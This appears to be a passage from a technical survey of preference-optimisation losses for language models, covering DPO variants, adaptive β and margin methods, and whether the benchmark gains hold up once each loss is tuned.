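While the penalty is active, the update follows $(1+\kappa)g_w - g_l$ instead of $g_w - g_l$. The preferred response then gains probability if $(1+\kappa)\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. In the example, this requires κ above 0.2. Since the penalty is inside the sigmoid, β scales both parts of the update and does not affect this condition.

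At κ = 0.1, the penalty in the example only slows the fall. A very large κ makes the loss very sensitive to small declines. At κ = 50, a fall of 1 in the preferred response's log-probability cancels a gap of 50. The pair's gradient then returns to half its maximum, and nearly all of it raises the preferred response. Once that response is back at its reference probability, the penalty is zero and ordinary DPO can lower the probability again. DPO-Positive therefore tends to hold the preferred response near its starting probability, whereas a supervised term keeps raising it.

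### DPO-Shift

The loss can also put less weight on the rejected response. The reason given in *Rethinking DPO* is that the logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities. Halving the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the log-probability gap as much as doubling the preferred one's from 0.4 to 0.8.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a constant $f$ between 0 and 1:

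$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - f\,\hat r_l\big)$$

The preferred response now gains probability if $\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds $f\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, which in the example requires $f$ below 0.83. But a smaller $f$ also slows the growth of the gap. At $f$ = 0.8, the gap initially grows about 75% as fast as under DPO. At $f$ = 0.5, it initially grows about 38% as fast, and the rejected response gains probability too.

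Yang and colleagues proved that this trade-off arises whenever the two gradients overlap but the rejected response's squared gradient is larger than the overlap. They then measured how often each condition holds on UltraFeedback test pairs, using a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. A smaller $f$ would help the preferred response for 71.4% of pairs and slow the growth of the gap for 81.7%.

In their training runs, lowering $f$ from 0.95 to 0.5 likewise made preferred responses more probable and reduced the share of test pairs ranked correctly. Even at 0.99, preferred responses were noticeably more probable than under DPO, with almost no loss of ranking accuracy.

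Setting $f$ above 1 is dangerous. At $f$ = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text, probably because it could reduce the loss by making both responses less probable. For example, lowering both log-probabilities by 100 at this setting increases $\hat r_w - f\hat r_l$ by 5β. With $f$ below 1, making both responses more probable reduces the loss.

The table shows some of the scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10.

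| $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.65 | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Small values of $f$ clearly hurt both models, but the evidence that values near 1 help is weak. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings per model, including schedules that change $f$ during training, and only seven beat DPO on Llama and only three on Qwen. The best settings also differed between the two models.

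Their other tests were set up in a way that partly favours DPO-Shift. At $f$ = 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so the typical probability per token was about 22% instead of 5%. This confirms that the method reduces displacement, but it doesn't show that the model's own answers are better. DPO-Shift also won head-to-head comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response was to it.

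### Removing pairs that are too similar

Filtering removes the pairs expected to cause the most displacement, without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues tested it on the models whose refusal rates had fallen after DPO training on their own responses. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which use averages of hidden embeddings instead of sums.

For comparison, they trained on all the pairs with a supervised term, choosing the λ that gave the most refusals on the training prompts. The supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised the rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

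The table shows how the average log-probability of preferred responses changed over the training set.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering gave the highest refusal rates even though the preferred refusals became much less probable. Most of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. A developer choosing by the log-probability of preferred responses would have picked the supervised term instead of filtering.

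The result is less general than it looks because the filter tends to keep pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, and those pairs train refusal most directly. A rule that simply dropped pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers might have worked as well.

The filtered set was also tiny, with about 18 pairs (5% of about 370 training prompts). If the filtered runs also lasted one epoch with batches of 32, the models received a single update, compared with 12 on the full set. Less training could explain why refusal rates didn't fall, though not why they rose. Training on 18 randomly chosen pairs would help separate the effect of filtering from that of less training. The supervised term may also have been at a disadvantage, since the best λ for Gemma was the largest one tried.

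Razin and colleagues have not tested CHES filtering on general chat data, so the 5% threshold is not a safe default there. Developers working with such data more often filter by the difference in quality scores, which is a different measure from embedding similarity. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes keeping helpfulness pairs only if their scores differ by at least 2 on a ten-point scale and the better answer scores above 6.

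Strict filters of this kind can make models worse. *COIG-P* (2025) reports that a Qwen2 7B model generally improved as the minimum score difference rose to 2.0, then gradually got worse above that. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), discarding the 90% of pairs with the smallest differences sharply lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks. Pairs of similar answers may still be worth keeping for another use, since *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that they can contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for a loss that widens the gap directly.

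### Does preventing displacement improve the answers?

The case for preventing displacement is strongest when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, probability lost by a correct solution usually goes to a wrong one, so Razin and colleagues regard almost any displacement as catastrophic. They suggest this explains why several teams have seen maths and reasoning scores drop after DPO. Their refusal experiment also supports prevention, since the supervised term stopped the models from becoming less safe.

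Shi and colleagues saw better factual recall in models that assigned preferred responses higher probability, which gives some further support. But this is a correlation across training runs with different settings, so it doesn't show that adding a supervised term would improve recall.

The same team's results are less encouraging for open-ended answers. They trained with DPO at three values of β and added a supervised term at four weights. The term had little effect on the quality of the model's answers when it barely changed the likelihood of preferred responses, and could make the answers worse when it raised that likelihood. Shi and colleagues recommend adjusting the weight during training based on the entropy and combined probability of the most likely tokens, instead of trying to keep preferred responses as probable as possible.

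Results for a more recent loss, SquaredPO, also suggest that displacement may do limited harm. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* attributes part of the displacement to the KL penalty. When the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, it is lowest if each response has about 37% of its reference probability. SquaredPO uses a penalty that is lowest at the reference probability. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced displacement and overoptimisation, but its developers describe its benchmark performance only as competitive with DPO's. If displacement were doing much harm in that setting, one would expect a clearer gain.

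Keeping preferred responses probable can also do harm, because a preferred response is only better than the rejected one. Olmo 3's pairs, for example, use completions that are no longer useful as demonstrations. Adding a supervised term on such pairs would teach the model to imitate mediocre answers as well as to learn from the contrast between the two responses.

*AIR* (2025) offers indirect evidence on how much the quality of the preferred response matters. It compared DPO training on pairs whose preferred responses scored at least 8 with training on pairs where they scored 6 or less, while controlling the difference in score within pairs. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave results 9.35 points better overall. The paper didn't test a supervised term, but adding one would probably make weak preferred responses more harmful, because the model would be trained to copy them directly.

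A supervised term therefore makes the most sense when the preferred responses are good enough to serve as demonstrations and most alternatives are wrong. Developers have less reason to add one by default in general chat training, where displacement is often harmless.

Even when the supervised term works as intended, it protects only the responses it is applied to. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports eight runs of a length-normalised DPO loss with a supervised weight of 0.5, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Preferred responses stayed about as probable as before, and at least 96% of the reward gap came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. Accuracy at extracting fields from financial filings hardly changed. But accuracy fell by 30 points at sorting queries under five labels, a task absent from the preference data, and the log-probability of the correct labels fell by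 about 1.5 per token. The study had no runs without the supervised term, so these drops might have been larger without it.

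## Methods that set β or the margin automatically

The remedies for displacement add constants to losses that already have one or two. Other methods are meant to reduce some of the tuning. Because the best β depends on the training data, they calculate β or the margin from that data, either once before training or repeatedly during it. Most score a few points above DPO or SimPO in their developers' own tests, but only ξ-DPO and SimPER leave fewer constants to set than SimPO does. Most of the others still need a starting value for the constant they adapt.

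### Adjusting β during training

β-DPO recalculates β for every batch. Wu and colleagues use the rule

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

where β₀ is the developer's starting value, $\bar M$ is the batch's average reward gap (β₀Δ), $M_0$ is a running average of that gap, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6. If Δ averages 20 in the current batch and 15 in the running average, the reward gaps are 2.0 and 1.5, and β rises to 0.13. β-DPO also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose gaps are far from the running average.

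On HH-RLHF, β-DPO raised the win rate from 51.5% to 57.1% for Pythia-2.8B and from 42.8% to 48.7% for Pythia-1.4B. The baseline was DPO with its default β of 0.1 rather than a tuned value.

Because $M_0$ follows the average gap, β tends to stay close to β₀, so the rule won't find a larger β if the whole dataset needs one. β-DPO reached 51.3% when 30% of the pairs had responses of very different quality, but 34.9% when 40% did. Plain DPO reached 29.2% at the 40% share. A larger fixed β might have done as well as β-DPO there, since larger values helped on such pairs.

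Wu and colleagues tried α from 0.2 to 2.0, and performance usually peaked between 0.6 and 1.0. They describe the method as insensitive to the share of pairs it drops, but in their appendix the best share was 30% for Pythia-2.8B and 50% for Pythia-410M.

An α that is too large can ruin the model. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β-DPO on HelpSteer3. The trained model won only 8.7% of comparisons with a DPO model, and its AlpacaEval answers were about four times as long. But their version of β-DPO leaves β₀ out of the reward gap, so with β₀ = 0.05, their α of 0.2 acts like an α of 4 in the original formula. That is twice the largest value that Wu and colleagues tested, so the failure is weak evidence against β-DPO as published.

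Wu and colleagues also got poor results from setting β separately for each pair, which lowered the win rate on the 40% mixture to 16.8%. Their rule can produce extreme values of β for single pairs. At α = 0.6, β becomes negative when a pair's reward gap is more than 1.7 below the running average, unless the code prevents it.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the per-pair changes small. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the model would behave if β were slightly lower or higher. It needs no extra training for this, because dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies the optimal policy's log-ratio to the reference model by 1 + ε, apart from normalisation. The method can therefore combine next-token scores that DPO already computes:

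$$f_{\text{ref}} + (1+\varepsilon)(f_\theta - f_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and reference models' scores. ε-DPO lowers β for a pair if the preferred response's log-probability advantage grows steadily as β falls, raises β if the advantage grows as β rises, and otherwise leaves β unchanged.

If the estimate were exact for whole responses, lowering β would increase the advantage whenever Δ is positive. ε-DPO would then lower β for pairs the model has learned and raise it for pairs it gets wrong. β-DPO does nearly the reverse, raising β when the average gap is large. Papers report gains for both methods, so these results don't show which direction is right.

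### Adjusting the margin for each pair

Methods in this group keep a loss of the form $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \gamma_i)$ and choose a separate margin $\gamma_i$ for each pair. γ-PO, from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, finds the margins by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w^{(i)} - \hat r_l^{(i)} - \gamma_i\big) + c\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u), \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j}$$

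where $u$ is the uniform distribution and $c$ controls how unequal the margins can become. (The paper calls this constant τ.) Reducing a margin lowers the loss most when the pair's reward gap is small, so γ-PO moves margin from ambiguous pairs to well-separated ones. Its developers regard the ambiguous pairs as likely noise.

The developer still sets a base margin γ₀. In Khorasani and colleagues' reimplementation, the margins always average γ₀, so the method redistributes the margin but does not set its average.

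Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, but the raw win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the Arena-Hard score rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. This gain is small relative to the noise, since the 95% intervals for other methods on that model are about ±1.5 to 2 points.

AlphaDPO (2025) also adapts SimPO's margin for each pair. According to Fan and colleagues, it needs an initial γ and another constant, α, and it brings back the reference model that SimPO removed. They list three values of γ and four of α to try, so a full search would take 12 runs at each β.

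Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, base the margin on how much the prompt raises each response's probability. They measure this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y)$, which discounts generic phrases that are probable after any prompt. With δ as the preferred response's PMI minus the rejected one's, their method, RMiPO, sets

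$$\gamma_i = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,\delta)}$$

A pair with δ at or below zero gets the full margin. At δ = 3, the margin is above its lower limit by 5% of the distance between the two limits. Ambiguous pairs therefore get larger margins than well-separated ones, which is the opposite of what γ-PO does.

β scales the gradient and also changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. Liao and colleagues regard it as only a multiplier, so they adapt γ. They acknowledge that RMiPO needs a β in a reasonable range and is meant to avoid tuning rather than to reduce the number of constants. It replaces SimPO's single γ with two limits.

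### Margins from annotators and a learned scale

Khorasani and colleagues use information that most preference losses ignore. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators also record how strongly they prefer the better response. With the strength $k$ running from 1 to 3, the main version of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\Delta - \gamma_0 k}{q(x)}\right)$$

At β = 0.05 and γ₀ = 1, the numerator reaches zero at a log-ratio gap of 20 for a weak preference and 60 for a strong one. The scale $q(x)$ depends on the prompt and controls how sharply the loss changes around that point. Before the final training run, a small network learns to set $q(x)$ between 0.5 and 2. To get the network's training data, the researchers first train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure each model's log-ratio gaps on the held-out fifth.

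A second version divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length and, to compensate, multiplies β by the typical response length in the training data. For HelpSteer3, this gives a β of 0.05 × 364.5, or about 18.2.

The table shows win rates against a DPO model, in per cent, with 95% intervals. A reward model judged the answers.

| Method | HelpSteer2, 1B model, 224 prompts | HelpSteer3, 8B model, 800 prompts |
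|---|---|---|
| DPO with margin γ₀$k$ only | 52.2 (45.8 to 58.7) | 54.8 (51.4 to 58.2) |
| γ-PO added to DPO | 55.8 (49.3 to 62.3) | 49.8 (46.4 to 53.2) |
| SimPO | 63.0 (56.7 to 69.2) | 58.9 (55.6 to 62.4) |
| Margin and learned scale | 60.3 (54.0 to 66.5) | 55.8 (52.4 to 59.2) |
| The same, length-normalised | 64.7 (58.5 to 71.0) | 65.3 (62.0 to 68.6) |

With 224 prompts, the interval for DPO with a margin runs from a clear loss to a clear win. SimPO and the length-normalised method are also too close to tell apart on that test. The intervals reflect only the choice of prompts, not the choice of configuration or variation between training runs. Every model in the table used the same seed.

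The DPO baseline may also have been easy to beat. The researchers list the values they tried for most of the other methods, but none for DPO's β, which they fixed at 0.05. γ-PO was unlikely to help much, because their search selected the smallest base margin, 0.02.

The most informative comparison is between the length-normalised method and a copy with $q$ fixed at 1. On 800 prompts, the model with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (54.3 to 61.0). Both models used the same margins, so DPO's settings can't explain the difference, though the learned scale required five auxiliary models.

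The method's sensitivity to γ₀ is uncertain. On the 224 prompts, the version without length normalisation had win rates of 54.5% at γ₀ = 0.5, 60.3% at 1.0 and 54.2% at 1.5, but the intervals overlap heavily. The restrictions on the learned scale mattered less. Removing the penalty that keeps $q$ near 1 and the rule that centres it there changed the 800-prompt results by less than 2 points.

### ξ-DPO: a target taken from the data

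ξ-DPO replaces both of SimPO's constants with a single target, which the developer can calculate before training. It starts from SimPO's average log-probabilities per token, $a_w$ for the preferred response and $a_l$ for the rejected one, and divides their difference by the size of their sum:

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Multiplying both averages by β would leave $m$ unchanged, so $m$ does not depend on β. The ratio $m$ always lies between −1 and 1. Fan and colleagues give the example of averages of −1 and −3, for which $m$ is 2/4, or 0.5. Averages of −10 and −30 give the same ratio, although the difference between them is ten times as large.

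The loss is then a squared distance from the target ξ, much like IPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \big[\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi - m)\big]^2$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. A pair that has passed the target therefore has almost no gradient, whereas IPO would pull it back toward the target. Without LeakyReLU, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

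Take a pair for which the starting model slightly favours the rejected response, with ξ = 0.35.

| | At the start | Partway | Past the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_w$ (preferred) | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| $a_l$ (rejected) | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Ratio $m$ | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| ξ − $m$ | 0.49 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Loss | 0.243 | 0.010 | about 0 |

Each update treats the denominator as a constant, so the gradient with respect to $a_w - a_l$ is $-2(\xi - m)/|a_w + a_l|$ for pairs below the target. Pairs with more probable text get larger updates. The gradient is five times as large when both averages are −0.2 as when both are −1. The scale of the log-probabilities therefore still affects each pair's weight in training, although it no longer affects the target.

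To choose ξ, the developer calculates $m$ for every training pair under the starting model and takes a high quantile. Fan and colleagues count data as "low-gap" if a strong reward model labelled it. They recommend the 90th to 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 97th to 99.9th for "high-gap" data.

| Training data | Class | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Percentile used | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
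| Mistral | high-gap | 0.23 | 0.41 | 99.9th | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, weaker labeller | high-gap | 0.33 | 0.60 | 99.9th | 0.90 |
| Llama 3, stronger labeller | low-gap | 0.35 | 0.64 | 95th | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 | low-gap | 0.28 | 0.63 | 95th | 0.28 |

The two Llama 3 datasets have nearly the same measured distribution, so the classification accounts for nearly all of the difference between their targets of 0.90 and 0.35. A target of 0.35 requires the rejected response's average log-probability to be about twice as far below zero as the preferred response's, while a target of 0.90 requires it to be 19 times as far.

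Within the recommended ranges, the choice of quantile has little effect. The length-controlled win rate went from 56.4% at the 90th percentile to 57.5% at the 95th on the low-gap Llama 3 data, and from 32.4% at the 97th to 33.2% at the 99.9th on Mistral. Using a percentile from the other class's range did more harm. Mistral fell to 29.3% at the 95th percentile, and the low-gap Llama 3 model fell to 19.2% at the 99.9th, the collapse described earlier. A developer who misjudges the labeller could therefore lose far more than ξ-DPO usually gains.

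Fan and colleagues also applied the rule to a new task, writing database queries, where a program could check the results. The 95th percentile gave ξ = 0.26 and an accuracy of 69.0%. The rule worked without a search, but SimPO also reached 68.7% without one, using the settings from its original paper.

### SimPER: no constants in the loss

SimPER, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025, has neither β nor γ. It uses the inverse of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

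$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -e^{a_w} + e^{a_l}$$

The gradient of SimPER's loss with respect to a response's average log-probability $a$ has magnitude $e^a$. A rejected response with an average of −1 therefore gets a weight of 0.37, and one with an average of −3 gets only 0.05. The loss pushes only weakly on rejected responses that are already improbable, which should limit squeezing. Replacing $e^a$ in the loss with $e^{\beta a}/\beta$ would add a β, so SimPER in effect fixes β at 1.

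Fan and colleagues argue that SimPER performs poorly because it has no margin. In their reproduction on Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPER had a length-controlled win rate of 24.3%, against 33.2% for ξ-DPO. But SimPER's developers report gains of up to 5.7 points over earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2, and Liao and colleagues list SimPER at 37.8% on the same model, 5.7 points above SimPO.

The learning rate could explain much of this disagreement. Fan and colleagues trained SimPER with the learning rate and other settings they used for ξ-DPO, although the two losses weight pairs very differently. Their result shows that SimPER can do badly at a learning rate chosen for another loss, but not that a preference loss needs a margin.

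### How large the gains are

The table collects length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, with the baseline's score first.

| Method and baseline | Reported by | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO over DPO | Wu and colleagues | 21.0 → 23.6 | 40.4 → 43.4 |
| β-DPO's rule added to SimPO | Wu and colleagues | 28.5 → 30.5 | 44.4 → 46.0 |
| AlphaDPO over SimPO | Fan and colleagues | 30.2 → 32.3 | 43.8 → 46.6 |
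| ξ-DPO over SimPO | Fan and colleagues | 30.2 → 33.2 | 43.8 → 47.1 |
| ε-DPO over SimPO | Liao and colleagues | 32.1 → 35.6 | 44.7 → 46.4 |
| SimPER over SimPO | Liao and colleagues | 32.1 → 37.8 | 44.7 → 48.5 |
| RMiPO over SimPO | Liao and colleagues | 32.1 → 38.1 | 44.7 → 49.1 |

None of these scores has an uncertainty interval, and the baselines vary almost as much as the methods. SimPO's score on Mistral ranges from 28.5% to 32.1%. Wu and colleagues report 21.0% for DPO on Mistral, but Meng and colleagues report 26.8%, which is higher than β-DPO's 23.6%. A better-tuned baseline could therefore erase some of the smaller gains.

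Liao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline extensively, but their DPO and SimPO scores exactly match those reported by Meng and colleagues. They probably took these scores from the earlier paper, which would mean the table compares results from separately run experiments. Even if the scores are comparable, they offer little support for adapting the margin with mutual information, because RMiPO beats SimPER by at most 0.6 points on these two models.

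### Where the sensitivity went

| Method | Constants in the loss or its adaptation rule |
|---|---|
| DPO | β |
| SimPO | β, γ |
| β-DPO | β₀, α, share of pairs dropped, speed of the running average |
| ε-DPO | starting β, ε |
| γ-PO with SimPO | β, γ₀, $c$ |
| AlphaDPO | β, starting γ, α |
| RMiPO | β, γ_min, γ_max |
| Margin and learned scale | β, γ₀, limits on $q$, penalty on $q$ |
| ξ-DPO | quantile, chosen after classifying the data |
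| SimPER | none |

A method can add constants without needing more tuning, because some can stay at their defaults. For instance, Wu and colleagues found that β-DPO's running average did at least as well as the fixed thresholds they tried in its place. But β-DPO mostly replaces sensitivity to β with sensitivity to α, and β₀ still sets the general level of β. γ-PO likewise depends on γ₀. ξ-DPO reduces sensitivity within each class of data, but it relies on a classification that can go badly wrong.

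SimPER removes the loss constants, but as with every method here, the developer must still choose the learning rate. In the SimPO runs on Llama 3, changing only the learning rate changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than any gain in the table of win rates above.

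## Whether one loss beats another once both are tuned

Most of the gains in the previous section were a few points on AlpacaEval 2. A difference that small can come from a better loss, more hyperparameter tuning, or a benchmark that suits one method. Comparisons that tune each loss usually find that DPO, IPO and SimPO score similarly, and that their ranking changes between benchmarks.

### What a larger search adds to a score

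Every benchmark score is partly luck, so the best of many runs tends to be a lucky one. The values that Meng and colleagues list make 48 combinations for SimPO (two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates) and 12 for DPO (three values of β and the same learning rates).

The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true score on average if all the settings were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed. The last column uses the standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points that the paper gives for DPO's and SimPO's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

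| Settings tried | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| 48 | 2.2 | 2.2 to 3.1 |

Choosing from 48 settings instead of 12 therefore adds about 0.6 standard errors, or 0.6 to 0.8 points. SimPO led the best rival method by 3.6 to 4.8 points on length-controlled win rate. The standard error would have to be about 6 points for search size alone to produce a 3.6-point lead.

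This calculation is rough. All the models answered the same 805 prompts, so their errors are partly shared, which makes the excess smaller, but the standard deviations leave out random variation between training runs. A larger search can also find a setting that really is better, an advantage that a rival loss with a smaller search doesn't have.

The size of the rivals' hyperparameter searches is also evidence against luck as the explanation for SimPO's lead. In three of the four setups the best rival was R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises differences in length, and its search ranges also allow 48 combinations. SLiC's ranges allow 64, but it finished at least 8 points behind SimPO in every setup.

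Luck matters more when a paper tunes its own method and leaves the baseline at a default. The best of 48 settings would then beat a single baseline run by 2 to 3 points, even if the two losses were equally good. Several of the gains claimed for automatic methods are no larger than that.

The usual remedy is to choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Meng and colleagues name no separate set for choosing settings. They say they tuned each baseline thoroughly and reported its best performance, so all their scores are probably somewhat too high. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports using the benchmark to choose the weight of a supervised term added to DPO. Of the five weights tried, 0.03 had the best AlpacaEval 2 score and was kept for the main comparison. The tuned method was a baseline, so the bias worked against the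 paper's own proposal.

Validation loss on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for tuning on a separate set of prompts. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and β values. On a scale where 0 is the best setting for chat quality and 1 the worst, the setting with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, it was the worst in the grid for chat quality.

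### Where the search looks

A large search doesn't help if the good values lie outside its range. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses on the same chat data that Meng and colleagues had used for their base models. They tried a wider range of constants, and many of the best ones fell outside the earlier ranges.

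| Constant | Range in the SimPO paper | Best for Llama 3.2 3B | Best for Llama 3.1 8B | Best for Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO β | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| IPO τ | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SimPO β | 2.0 to 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The difference is most striking for IPO. In the SimPO paper, IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% on Mistral-Base, below DPO's 15.1%. In the later study, it had the highest such rate of all eight losses on Mistral 7B, at 24.5%. Its best τ in that study, 0.001, sets a target of 500 for the log-ratio gap, while the smallest τ in the SimPO paper's search set a target of 50. If both teams' code summed log-probabilities over tokens, as their formulas do, the SimPO paper's search left out the values at which IPO works best.

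That weakens the earlier evidence against IPO, but it gives little support to the argument that motivated the loss. Many pairs may never reach a target margin of 500, so IPO may have done well because its target did little to limit the margin. The ranking of DPO and IPO also isn't settled. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, searched settings for DPO and IPO separately and found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2.

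Later papers often copy search ranges from earlier ones. For example, *ξ-DPO* (May 2026) lists the same ranges for DPO and IPO as the SimPO paper. Even the wider search by Gorbatovski and colleagues may have been too narrow in places, since DPO, IPO and SimPO all did best on Mistral 7B at the lowest learning rate they tried, $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium. They trained on one dataset of safety and helpfulness preferences and tested on prompts from another, HH-RLHF. A reward model scored the answers. At their best settings, the three losses had average scores within 0.05 points of one another, with DPO at 1.6. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's.

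DPO's best model beat SimPO's best on 47.5% of prompts, but its win rate fell to 44.3% when the researchers compared the models at the 75th percentile of each search. They conclude that SimPO and length-normalised DPO are safer choices for someone who can do only a few runs.

That conclusion depends on the search ranges. DPO's range included β values of 0.3 and 0.5, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. SimPO's ranges covered the values its developers had already found to work. DPO might have looked just as robust if its search had covered only small β values.

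Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between two families of losses than between DPO and SimPO. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (which compares the odds of the two responses) are pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four losses tested are pointwise, which means they push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise losses between 13.5% and 17.3%, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points.

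The split between pairwise and pointwise losses is unlikely to come from a single lucky setting, because on AlpacaEval 2 the average of each pairwise loss's three best settings was higher than that of any pointwise loss. The researchers suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on raising or lowering both responses' scores together, which doesn't change their order. The split was less clear on a 3-billion-parameter model. On TL;DR summaries, models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, so the task was too easy to separate the losses.

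They also trained Qwen2.5 models on maths preferences and tested them on six sets of problems with checkable answers. This time SimPO came last of the four original pairwise losses at both 7 and 14 billion parameters, even though its hyperparameter search was by far the largest. Its best β was 20, the highest value tried, so searching higher values might have improved its results. The reported spread over four seeds is small, but it appears to come from repeating the evaluation rather than the training.

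Zhao and colleagues tested which components of existing losses help. Adding a target margin to DPO steadily lowered its performance, as expected if the reference model already supplies a margin for each pair. They also mixed SimPO's constant margin with the reference model's, weighted by α, where α = 0 gives SimPO and α = 1 gives length-normalised DPO. An intermediate α did better than either end. But a search over α that includes both ends will always select a value that scores at least as well as both on the benchmark used for tuning, so a small gain there would be weak evidence for mixing.

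Comparing losses at equal settings, without tuning each one, can be misleading. Li (2026) did this in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 other losses on pairs made from GSM8K problems, with five seeds per loss. None of the 19 significantly beat DPO, and SimPO was worst, 11.5 points behind DPO.

SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which gives a threshold γ/β of 5, whereas the tuned thresholds in the SimPO paper were between 0.12 and 0.8. A threshold of 5 is met only when the preferred response's tokens are about 148 times as probable as the rejected one's, and with β = 0.1 the gradient shrinks very little as the gap widens. The result is therefore very weak evidence about how SimPO performs at sensible settings.

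The lack of significant winners is also only weak evidence that the losses are equal. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. A loss with the same variation would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant under Li's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Li also reports that a software fault made the final training losses of 12 of the 20 methods identical across seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in their accuracy.

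At 7 billion parameters, with the same β and γ, SimPO came first on GSM8K with 85.8%, 2 points ahead of DPO. Li attributes this lead partly to neater formatting. A more lenient rule for finding the final answer lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points, more than its lead over DPO.

The table compares the sizes of the searches with the results.

| Comparison | DPO settings | SimPO settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
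| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 12 | 48 | SimPO ahead by 3.8 to 6.4 points |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, reward-model score | 5, times shared settings | 24, times shared settings | nearly equal |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 18 | 7 | SimPO ahead by 2.5 points |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 24 | up to 264 | DPO ahead by 1.3 points |
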